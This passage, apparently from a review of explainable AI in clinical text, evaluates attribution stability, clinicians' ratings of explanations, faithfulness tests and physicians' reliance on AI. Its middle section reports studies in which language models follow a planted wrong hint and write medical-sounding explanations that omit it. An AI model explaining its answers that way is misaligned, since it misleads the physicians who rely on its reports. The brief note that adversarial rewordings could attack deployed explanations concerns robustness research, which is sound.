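What the experts originally judged partly explains this. Wang, Afzal and colleagues (2018) created *MedSTS* to help remove repeated text from patient records. Two clinical experts scored 1,068 sentence pairs from 0 to 5, and their chance-corrected agreement was good, at 0.67. But the scale is lenient. An inhaler prescription for "2 puffs" and one for "1-2 puffs" illustrate a score of 5, complete equivalence. A normal heart rate with atrial fibrillation and a slow heart rate with first-degree heart block illustrate a score of 3, for sentences that are "roughly equivalent" but differ in important information. This leniency may be acceptable for finding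 repeated text, but a coder would assign different codes to the two heart patients.

The model that predicts the experts' scores also introduces errors. Yang and colleagues trained it on 7,249 pairs of general English sentences and 1,642 clinical pairs from a later collection. Its scores correlated at 0.91 with the experts' on 412 new pairs, the best result they report. But for pairs that experts scored above 2.5, the model was off by an average of 0.46 points. If *DARE* divides the five-point score by five, that error becomes about 0.09, slightly more than the average text distance of 0.08 in the drug reviews. In that case, the denominator of r(s) can be mostly error for a single review.

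Yang and colleagues suspect that the model gives higher scores to sentences with many words in common. Averaging over many reviews would reduce random errors but not a consistent bias like this. In one test pair, the first sentence was about a patient who went home without further "questions or concerns", and the second was a request to call with any "questions or concerns". The experts gave the pair 0 and the model gave it 2.5. Texts altered by DARE keep at least 95% of their words, so this bias would make almost any replacement look harmless.

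Replacing no more than 0.5% of the words in discharge summaries lowered the similarity to between 0.82 and 0.88, while replacing up to 5% of the words in a drug review left it at about 0.92. The replaced words in the summaries may have mattered more, but it seems likelier that a model trained on pairs of sentences gives unreliable scores for documents of 2,500 words. *DARE* doesn't report scoring each summary against an identical copy, which would be an easy check.

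The attributions can change a lot even under mild rewordings, and the cosines that measure this don't depend on the similarity score. In a review of a laxative, the search changed little more than "thankfully" to "recently" and "severe pain" to "constant pain", and the cosine fell to 0.16. But where a rewording changes the meaning, a doctor may be right to want a different explanation. "Invasion" and "proliferation" indicate different traits of cancer, so an expert might give the altered abstract different labels. The fault in that case is that the prediction stayed the same, but r(s) counts the change in the explanation as the fault.

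### Plausible text and plausible explanations

Ivankay and colleagues first use plausibility in the usual sense, as a property of explanations, but their formula includes it only through the distance between texts. A low distance is supposed to mean that a clinician would accept the altered note as a natural version of the original. It does not measure whether a clinician would accept the altered highlight.

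Suppose an explanation for heart failure highlights "reduced ejection fraction", but highlights commas after one rewording and "furosemide" after another. The two changes could have the same cosine and the same r(s). A physician would notice the commas and probably distrust the explanation. But "furosemide" looks reasonable, so a physician who saw only the reworded note would have no reason to suspect that the highlight depended on one doctor's choice of words. Ivankay and colleagues set out to measure this danger, but their score doesn't distinguish it from the harmless case of the commas.

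To test their claim, clinicians would first read the original and altered notes and reject any pair that differed in medical meaning. They would then rate the highlights on the remaining notes without knowing which version was the original. The important figure would be how often they found both highlights convincing even though the highlights differed. The examples in *DARE* suggest that the first step would remove many pairs, so the true r(s) for medically equivalent rewordings could be lower than the published values. It could also be higher, since the search did not look for the least noticeable change.

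### Stable but unfaithful

A method that highlighted the first ten words of every summary would have an r(s) of zero because no replacement could change its attributions, but a reader would learn nothing about the classifier from them. Stability alone therefore guarantees very little, although a coder who sees a stable explanation knows that a slightly different wording would probably have produced the same one.

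An unstable explanation can still be faithful. For example, a summary might mention both a reduced ejection fraction and furosemide, when the classifier needs only one of them to predict heart failure. A small rewording might switch the classifier from one to the other without changing the predicted code. A faithful explanation would then have to change, because the classifier itself is unstable.

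The same-prediction condition can't exclude this, because it checks only the label. In the diabetes review with "blood glucose", the classifier's confidence in its rating fell from 1.0 to 0.77, so something in its calculation had changed, and the attributions may have correctly reflected that. A removal test on both versions would help. If deleting the newly highlighted words lowers the score for the altered text but not for the original, the classifier probably relies on different words in the two versions.

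Ivankay and colleagues follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating stability as one part of faithfulness. They acknowledge that they tested no other part and that they assumed, without checking, that the attributions to some extent reflect the classifier's behaviour. They leave the question of whether FAR makes explanations more faithful to future work. FAR could even make explanations less faithful if the classifier learned to keep its gradients steady while the basis for its predictions continued to shift.

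### Worst cases and ordinary rewording

The search doesn't try every possible rewording, so a better search might find larger changes in the explanation. Ivankay and colleagues warn that a classifier that withstands DARE may still fail against a stronger attack, and that DARE itself could help someone attack the explanations of a system already in use. DARE needs access to the classifier's gradients, which an outsider would normally lack. But Ivánkay (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Estimating and Improving the Robustness of Attributions in Text*, reports that rewordings also transfer between classifiers and attribution methods, so an attacker could prepare them on a different system.

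For a hospital, how much highlights vary between notes that different doctors would naturally write matters more than the worst case, because few doctors will search for the wording that most damages an explanation. A worst-case measure doesn't measure that natural variation. *DARE* also doesn't report the effect of replacing words at random, which would give some idea of how unusual its worst cases are.

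Later research on stability has mainly used general text. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) combines training for robustness with training guided by explanations. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) reports that existing attribution methods tend to pick out the same keywords for similar categories, so a classifier trained with their guidance can confuse those categories. The same could happen with neighbouring ICD codes, whose evidence often shares most of its words.

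*Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) comes closer to measuring ordinary variation. It automatically generates similar versions of restaurant and business reviews and measures how much the attribution of each adjective and noun varies between them. Its own explanation method, XPROB, gave words consistent scores across these versions. A medical version of this test could use several doctors' write-ups of the same case, which would remove the need for a similarity score.

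## Clinicians' ratings of highlights, similar patients and written explanations

No clinician rated the highlights in Miok and colleagues' study or in Ivankay and colleagues'. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025), 32 American clinicians compared four kinds of explanation for a classifier that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. They ranked written reasons first most often, and none ranked attention highlights first. But a separate language model wrote those reasons from only the patient's note and the classifier's prediction, without information about what had driven the prediction.

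### Four explanations of the same classifier

The classifier, UmlsBERT, is a transformer pre-trained on medical text. Its input is an admission note, which covers the patient's complaint, history, medications and physical examination. Hou and Wang trained it on about 34,000 cases from MIMIC-III, about 10% of which ended in death. It classified 87.9% of the test cases correctly, slightly fewer than the 89.6% it would have got by always predicting survival. This accuracy and its macro F1 of 66.4% imply that it identified about 38% of the deaths. They also imply that only about 41% of its predictions of death were correct, so an explanation that persuades clinicians to believe one would mislead them more often than not.

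| Explanation | What the clinician saw | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | words for and against the outcome, in two colours | the classifier's scores on altered notes |
| Attention | the top 30% of words, in shades of one colour | the classifier's attention weights |
| Similar patients | three past patients, with shared and differing medical terms in two colours | another version of UmlsBERT, trained to compare notes |
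| Free text | the top three reasons for and against the prediction | GPT-4, given the note and the prediction |

The similar patients are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search covered only past patients whose outcome matched the prediction. If the classifier predicted death, all three patients shown had died, even if the most similar patients in the records had survived. A clinician could easily mistake the three deaths for independent support for the prediction.

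### What the clinicians preferred

The participants included 25 nurses or nurse practitioners and only three doctors. Each saw one example of each of the four kinds of explanation, with a description of how it worked, and rated how understandable, reasonable and useful it was. They then ranked the four and commented on them.

| Explanation | Ranked first | Praise | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 15 | 16 found it intuitive, 15 accurate | some weak reasons, no measure of confidence |
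| LIME | 12 | 14 said the highlights matched their thinking | some irrelevant or repeated words |
| Similar patients | at most 5 | 9 liked the marked overlap, 7 found it clinically helpful | 14 wanted better quality, such as closer matches |
| Attention | 0 | 9 liked the single colour | 21 said the words had little relevance |

Participants clearly rejected attention, and several objected to highlights on words such as "of" and "with". Free text's lead over LIME is much less certain, because a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur about 70% of the time if people chose between them by tossing a coin. Hou and Wang also report an average rank of 4 out of 4 for similar patients in clinical use. This is inconsistent with the five first-place votes for similar patients, since an average of 4 would require every participant to rank them last.

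Preferences depended partly on available time. One participant said that highlights save time but that free text gives fuller reasoning when there is time to read it. Another thought free text could work like a nurse's note to a doctor. Trust was the hardest goal to achieve, and more participants said that similar patients and free text increased trust than said the same of either kind of highlight.

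Hou and Wang counted an explanation as "accurate" if it matched the clinicians' expectations and ways of thinking, so the 15 favourable comments on the accuracy of free text concern its plausibility. The researchers had also screened the examples for obviously incorrect or irrelevant content. A hospital could not do that for every patient, so its clinicians might see worse explanations than the participants did.

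### Explanations for models that do not read text

Experts can find an explanation plausible and still not want to use it. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) showed eight physicians from two German epilepsy centres ten real cases of brief loss of consciousness. The possible diagnoses were epileptic seizure, fainting and psychogenic seizure. The physicians read short case reports, but the model used 36 yes-or-no features instead of text.

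A program used templates to write the model's explanations as sentences of three types. An attribution named two features that supported the diagnosis. A counterfactual named features that, if different, would have led to another diagnosis, and an exclusion argument named features that ruled out the other diagnoses. The physicians found attributions the most plausible and the easiest to understand. But for all three types, most gave low scores to the statement that they would use a similar explanation with a colleague.

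In interviews, the physicians said they knew nothing about how reliable the predictions and explanations were. They also disliked getting the same kinds of argument for simple and difficult cases. The physicians' own explanations were more specific and often combined several patterns, such as calling a case typical of a diagnosis and then excluding the alternatives. A template explanation that cites two features may be plausible but still not enough to justify a diagnosis to another specialist.

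The plausibility ratings are probably too favourable to attributions. When LIME's top features were not on the medical experts' list of features relevant to the diagnosis, Liedeker and colleagues replaced them with less important features that were on it. For example, if the model relied heavily on a patient's age but the experts had listed only symptoms, the physicians would have rated a sentence about symptoms. Like Miok and colleagues' stopword filter, this replacement hides what the model used.

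*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) also compared types of explanation, but for a model that did not use text. The model used 55 features, such as vital signs and laboratory results over time, to predict whether a ward patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The 39 nurses and physicians saw three explanations for each of five synthetic patients. They rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), and ranked the five most important signs of risk before and after each explanation.

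| Average | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions scored highest on every measure, but they also contained more information. Brown and colleagues added to them any features that appeared in the other two explanations, so the attributions showed 5.6 features on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. Nearly half of the participants wanted to see several types of explanation together.

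The rankings are better evidence of influence than the ratings, because they record what participants did. But there was no correct ranking for comparison, so a change was not necessarily an improvement. The rise in trust is also hard to judge. All five patients were at high risk, and a physician had checked that they appeared to be, so the participants never saw a prediction that deserved less trust.

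### What a preference can establish

Clinicians who preferred free text in Hou and Wang's survey may mostly have liked having a good summary of the patient. GPT-4 gave reasons both for and against the prediction, so if the classifier had predicted survival instead of death, GPT-4 could have given much the same reasons with the headings swapped. Such a summary can be useful, and the reasons against a prediction may point clinicians to evidence that they would miss if only supporting words were highlighted, but the summary would be just as useful without the classifier.

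Clinicians' ratings of LIME's highlights, by contrast, depend on the classifier as well as on LIME. A faithful highlight looks sensible if the classifier relies on "intubated", but if it relies on the underscores that replace names in MIMIC records, the highlight looks absurd and a clinician will rightly reject it. GPT-4 would write sensible reasons in both cases. When a classifier relies on bad evidence, a preference survey therefore favours explanations that don't reflect how it works. Clinicians' ratings can still show whether they understand a format, have time to read it and find its content relevant.

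### Rating relevance, coherence and actionability separately

A single rating of "reasonable" can also combine several judgements. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 14-item checklist for explainable AI (XAI) that splits plausibility into three items, each rated on a four-point scale. Domain relevance is whether the explanation concerns things that matter for the task, coherence is whether it fits medical knowledge and the clinician's reasoning, and actionability is whether it helps the clinician decide what to do.

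Participants in Hou and Wang's survey praised LIME for highlighting "intubated", "unresponsive" and a patient's age. Suppose LIME produces these highlights for a predicted death, and three intensive-care clinicians score them. The scores below are invented.

| Item | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain relevance | very relevant | very relevant | relevant |
| Coherence | very coherent | coherent | coherent |
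| Actionability | not actionable | slightly actionable | not actionable |

All three find the highlights sensible but can do little with them, because nobody can change the patient's age and the team already knows that the patient is intubated. Asking only whether the highlights are reasonable would not reveal this.

Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding up the item scores, except to get an overall impression of usability. On a scale from 1 to 4, scores of 4, 3 and 1 have the same total as scores of 2, 2 and 4. The second set describes an irrelevant and incoherent explanation that still prompts action, which could be dangerous. They also recommend using several raters, because experts reason differently, and suggest summarising the answers as ordered categories.

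Correctness is a separate item, which compares explanations with a ground truth where one exists. For clinical text, the only reference available is usually passages marked by experts, so this item would again measure agreement. None of the 14 items involves a removal test. The checklist also advises showing users only highly relevant and actionable variables, which would hide a classifier's dependence on underscores or a hospital's name. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues more generally that checklists verify what an explanation states, whereas testing faithfulness requires an intervention.

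### Automatic scores for written explanations

In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) scored the plausibility and faithfulness of written explanations without human raters. They tested six small language models on questions about pain treatment (QPain) and biomedical research (PubMedQA), and had each model explain its own answers.

Plausibility is the average of correctness and consistency:

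correctness = similarity to an expert's explanation × (share of medical terms that match)^0.2

consistency = 1 − variance of the similarity scores

The share is the fraction of medical terms in the model's explanation that also appear in the expert's. The exponent softens the penalty for a low share, so an explanation keeps 76% of its similarity score even if only a quarter of its terms match. When the comparison of terms fails, a larger model predicts the question from the explanation, and the similarity between the predicted and real questions serves as a fallback.

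Consistency is measured across repeated and paraphrased questions, but it hardly distinguishes between models. Similarity scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. In one published example, an explanation had a similarity of 0.87 on the first attempt, but by the fifth it was nonsense and scored 0.32. Those two scores alone would still give a consistency of 0.93. All six models had a consistency of at least 0.96, so a model's plausibility is roughly 0.5 plus half its correctness.

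The faithfulness score combines tests of how the model responds to changes. In one, a larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the tested model scores well if it changes its answer to match. In another, the tested model lists five keywords that its answer depends on. The researchers delete all five, and if the model indicates that it lacks information, they delete them one at a time and count how often it answers "unknown".

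Shailya and colleagues describe a third test, which checks whether questions derived from the explanation can be answered using it. But 11 of the 12 published faithfulness scores equal the average of the other two tests' scores, so the third test seems to have had no effect on the results.

The final score is the harmonic mean of plausibility P and faithfulness F, 2PF / (P + F), which is low if either is low.

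| Model and questions | Plausibility | Opposite explanation | Keyword removal | Faithfulness | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, QPain | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3, QPain | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Gemma, PubMedQA | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, PubMedQA | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

The two models are about equally plausible, but which one is more faithful depends on the dataset. This difference may have little to do with their explanations. Gemma's score of zero may mean only that it rarely says that it lacks information. Another model, Meditron, gained points because it tended to answer "unknown" by default. The test with opposite explanations also rewards a model for following an argument that may be medically wrong.

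### A language model that can question the classifier

GPT-4 had no way to find out what Hou and Wang's classifier relied on. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) let GPT-4o experiment on BioLinkBERT, a classifier that judges whether a medical study has rigorous methods. GPT-4o could hide any tokens in the text and receive the classifier's new score. They told it to hide each token alone, then try 10 rounds of combinations, and then give every token an importance score.

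Zhou and colleagues validated these scores on 200 texts and compared them with SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They used an averaged form of comprehensiveness, which measures how far the classifier's score drops as more of the tokens scored as evidence of rigour are hidden, starting with the most important. For tokens scored as evidence against rigour, they measured the rise in the classifier's score instead. A higher result means the method ranked influential tokens better.

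| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.225 |
| SHAP | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o, shown the tokens | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o, shown only their positions | 0.025 |

GPT-4o's scores had almost no correlation with those of the other methods. It scored the word "pilot" as a sign of rigour, whereas the word counted against rigour under SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the criteria of the studies' appraisers.

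GPT-4o failed even though it had already received the effect of hiding each token, and a short program could have copied those numbers into a reasonable attribution. It seems to have had trouble handling hundreds of numbers, which a newer model might avoid by writing the program. The removal test exposed the failure, but a fluent paragraph based on the same scores could have convinced a reader who saw only the text.

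### Whether explanations mention what changed the answer

A written explanation can cite evidence that didn't affect the model's answer, or omit evidence that did. Several recent studies test for these faults by altering questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical licensing questions, and giving the altered versions to a language model that has already answered the originals. The model explains its own answers, not those of a separate classifier.

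Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, had GPT-4o remove one finding at a time from 30 questions about patients. They sampled 50 responses to each version from three models and estimated the effect of each removal:

effect = Σ p_new(y) × log [p_new(y) / p_old(y)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and p_old and p_new are their probabilities before and after the removal. With natural logarithms, if the probabilities of two answers shift from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the effect is about 0.31. A model's faithfulness is the correlation between these effects and how often its explanations present each finding as a reason.

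One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses food. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned the finding with the largest effect.

| Finding | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

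Average faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. GPT-4o also edited the questions and judged which findings the explanations cited. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes made errors.

Adding a misleading hint is a simpler test, because the researchers know what they changed. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) told three models that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while those from the other two models almost never did. A reader of those explanations would usually have seen medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint. Newer models have since replaced all three.

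In the same study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians distinguished between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. The physicians judged the answers on logic, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. Afolabi and colleagues describe these ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but a physician can judge all five without evidence of what drove the response.

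In their removal test, deleting the evidence for a stated step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. Their claim that deletions helped more than they harmed is misleading. Judging by the figures for ChatGPT-5, deletions made about 5% of its correct answers wrong and corrected about 33% of its wrong ones. Since it had 92 correct answers and only 8 wrong ones, more answers became wrong than became correct, and its accuracy fell by two points.

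Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, found that removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time across six models. The rate was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones, and they conclude that correct answers often have less faithful explanations. But a correct diagnosis may rest on several findings, so removing one may not change it. A model that is unsure may also change its answer by chance. OpenBioLLM's answers agreed in only 73% of repeated runs on unaltered questions.

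Their worked example has the same problem. The model's answer changed after "DiGeorge syndrome" was removed, but that phrase is the model's own diagnosis and does not appear in the published summary of the case. If the question did not contain the phrase either, there was nothing to remove, and the change was random. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds that citing facts that support an answer is a different ability from naming a realistic change that would make another answer better, and recommends scoring the two separately.

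Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested whether models' written reasoning reflects edits to a question, such as a different severity, an added negation or a new age. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. When the researchers changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", Llama 3.1 still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

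Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of a sample of edited questions, so keeping it was usually reasonable. Reasoning about the wrong form of a disease is clearly a fault, but failing to mention a new age may not be if age is irrelevant to the answer. The measure can also make a poor model look better than it is. Meditron had the best result, at 26%, but answered only 24% of questions correctly and often changed its answers after edits.

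Researchers could adapt these tests to Hou and Wang's arrangement, in which one model predicts and another explains. The most informative edits would change details that could matter to the classifier but not to a physician, such as the underscores. If filling in the underscores changed the predicted risk of death but GPT-4 still gave the same medical reasons, its explanation would have left out something that affected the prediction.

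## What convincing explanations do to physicians' decisions

Preference ratings, such as those in Hou and Wang's survey, can't show whether convincing explanations do harm, because clinicians may like an explanation and still ignore it when they decide. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded 46 physicians' answers before and after they saw a language model's answer and its cited sources. With this help, the physicians corrected many of their mistakes. But when the model was wrong and its sources looked supportive, physicians who had first answered correctly abandoned their answer about two-thirds of the time.

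### Exam questions answered with citations

The system, CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), answers dermatology questions. One language model searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, and repeats the search up to twice if it rates them insufficient. A second model, Llama-4 Scout, receives the ten best passages, chooses an answer and lists the passages it used.

Each physician worked through 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions in total. Every question had three steps:

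1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with relevant sentences highlighted, and marked each passage as supporting the answer or not.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

Physicians were told to judge support separately from whether they believed the answer, so their marks are judgements of plausibility. The study did not test faithfulness, meaning whether the passages had determined CORA's answer. On the larger set from which these questions came, Llama 4 was only 1.4 percentage points more accurate with the passages than without them, so it could probably have answered most of the questions from its training alone.

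This task is fairly close to text classification, because CORA reads a short text and picks one option from a list. But CORA's explanations quote reference works, while a highlight in ICD coding comes from the patient's own record.

### Two measures of reliance

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. These totals include many questions on which the physician and CORA agreed from the start, so Chanda and colleagues also used two measures that count only the decisions in which following CORA could help or hurt:

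relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to the AI's right one / decisions in which only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / decisions in which only the physician was right

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should both be as high as possible. A physician who always followed the AI would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that research on their validity across fields is still limited.

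The physicians scored 64.3% on relative AI reliance and 64.6% on relative self-reliance, so they were not following CORA blindly. But the results differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Only CORA was right: physician changed to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
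| Only the physician was right: physician kept the answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw no support rejected almost all wrong answers, but also two-thirds of the right ones. Those who saw support accepted most answers, whether right or wrong.

The table accounts for only 17 of the 23 lost answers. According to the published counts, physicians lost the other six when CORA had also given the right answer. That would be strange, and the paper doesn't explain it.

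### A good sign with costly exceptions

Physicians had good reason to take support seriously. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those where at least two saw support, compared with 65.8% of the rest.

The published percentages imply that physicians saw support for CORA's answer in the accompanying passage in 522 of the 644 decisions in which the answer was right (81%), but also in 46 of the 92 in which it was wrong (50%).

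Changing to a supported answer was still usually the right choice. When physicians saw support and only one of the two was right, CORA was right in 121 cases and the physician in 23. Even when physicians saw no support, CORA was right in 50 cases and the physician in 25. Someone who copied every answer from CORA would have scored 87.5%, about five percentage points more than the physicians did with its help.

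In this study, physicians rejected good advice and stuck with a wrong answer in 61 cases, and accepted bad advice and gave up a right one in 17. Chanda and colleagues still consider giving up a right answer the more dangerous error. One argument for their view is that the software causes this harm, whereas a physician who rejects good advice would have been wrong anyway.

The balance also depends on how often the system is right:

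net gain in right answers = a × A − (1 − s) × B

Here A is the number of decisions in which only the AI is right, B the number in which only the physician is right, a the relative AI reliance and s the relative self-reliance. For CORA, the gain is 0.643 × 171 − 0.354 × 48, or about 93 answers, before subtracting the six unexplained losses.

A weaker system would have a smaller A and a larger B. If physicians relied on it at the same rates as on CORA's supported answers, the losses would cancel the gains once B was about 1.2 times A. At the rates for unsupported answers, this would not happen until B was more than four times A. Physicians who find explanations convincing therefore have much less protection against a system that is often wrong.

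This matters for clinical text classifiers that are much less reliable than CORA, such as Hou and Wang's, which was wrong most of the times it predicted death. Physicians might learn from feedback to distrust such a classifier, but CORA's users got none, and a physician who never finds out how a case ended gets none either.

CORA's own accuracy may also be lower in practice. The study used only questions for which the model running the search judged that it had found sufficient evidence. Such questions made up 45% of the original set.

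### Why the split does not prove that citations cause harm

The gap between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The 95% ranges are 17% to 53% with support and 79% to 100% without it. These ranges account for differences between physicians but not between questions. Several physicians often answered the same question, so a few wrong answers with very convincing passages could have caused many of the 15 losses.

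A bigger problem is that physicians judged for themselves which answers had support, after seeing CORA's choice. A physician who was already unsure might have been more likely to see support and to change their answer. If so, the perceived support would partly result from being persuaded.

The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. Physicians might have accepted the same wrong answers without sources, or corrected some of their mistakes just by looking at the question again. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose an experiment that presents right and wrong answers either with no passages or with passages that support the answer, contradict it, or only match its topic.

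### Heatmaps that revealed a biased model

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned which clinicians received explanations. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

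The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas the model had used. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73.0%, with 95% ranges.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
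|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model considerably harmed clinicians' performance, with or without heatmaps. Clinicians who saw its heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who saw only its predictions, but the range for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps could therefore have prevented more than half the harm or made it slightly worse. This range is too wide to conclude as firmly as the abstract does that they did not mitigate the harm, but the study provides no evidence that they increased it.

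*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have been a warning. Such a heatmap accurately shows that the model had a bad reason for its prediction, as does a highlight on the fictional Northfield Hospital. Jabbour and colleagues therefore tested whether implausible explanations make clinicians more cautious, whereas the danger in the CORA study came from explanations that looked plausible.

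The result weakens the case for relying on clinicians to notice when a model uses bad evidence. Jabbour points out that they have to understand what the explanation means, and they can't see from a coloured area over the bones that the model has inferred the patient's age. The words "Northfield Hospital" beside a heart-failure code would be easier to recognise as a bad reason. The experiment is therefore limited as evidence about text classifiers, even though the clinicians also read a written description of each patient.

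### Written explanations for skin lesions

Orson Xu of Columbia University led an experiment on written explanations, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. It had nearly 800 participants, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics.

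In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes a study in which lay participants judged from pictures whether moles were cancerous. Primary care physicians had the harder task of listing the skin diseases that a picture might show. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw similar images, a heatmap or an explanation by a language model.

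DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that written explanations raised lay participants' accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the other formats did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. Lay participants were often more confident in their wrong answers after reading an explanation, and they found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

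Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even with a convincing explanation. Overall, AI help improved their accuracy by 17.7% with written explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. DHInsights reports that written explanations helped physicians judge when to be confident.

The two groups had different tasks, which could explain some of the contrast. But when Xu's team gave medical students the same diagnostic task as physicians, the students deferred more to wrong advice, which suggests that experience also matters.

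These physicians' results are harder to reconcile with those of the CORA study, where physicians lost about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. Part of the reason may be the type of explanation, since a physician can check a description of a mole against the picture, but a textbook passage may contain facts that the physician doesn't know. The measure may matter too, because an average over all wrong predictions combines explanations that persuade a physician with others that don't. The CORA results show how much such an average can hide.

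Xu's experiment used an image classifier, but the explanations were fluent prose, like GPT-4's reasons in Hou and Wang's survey. They are therefore the part of the experiment relevant to text classification.

### The wider evidence from medical imaging

Imaging has far more research of this kind. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The table includes only studies that measured an outcome directly.

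| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Safety" here means whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions uncritically. Few studies measured it, and their results are much less favourable than those for trust. One study deliberately included cases that the AI had misclassified, and clinicians followed its prediction in 86% of them. In the study with mixed results, explanations made clinicians more confident in both right and wrong predictions.

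The row for diagnostic decisions probably overstates the benefit of explanations. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues cite as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. Most of the improvement came from the predictions, and the further gain from heatmaps was not statistically significant. A study that compares explained AI only with no AI can't show how much of the improvement comes from the explanations.

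Emergency physicians who received AI predictions and heatmaps during real clinical shifts did not change their diagnoses. Explanations can do little good or harm if clinicians ignore the system.

The evidence is also generally weak. About two-thirds of the studies (33 of 51) had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60% of all the studies at high risk of bias.

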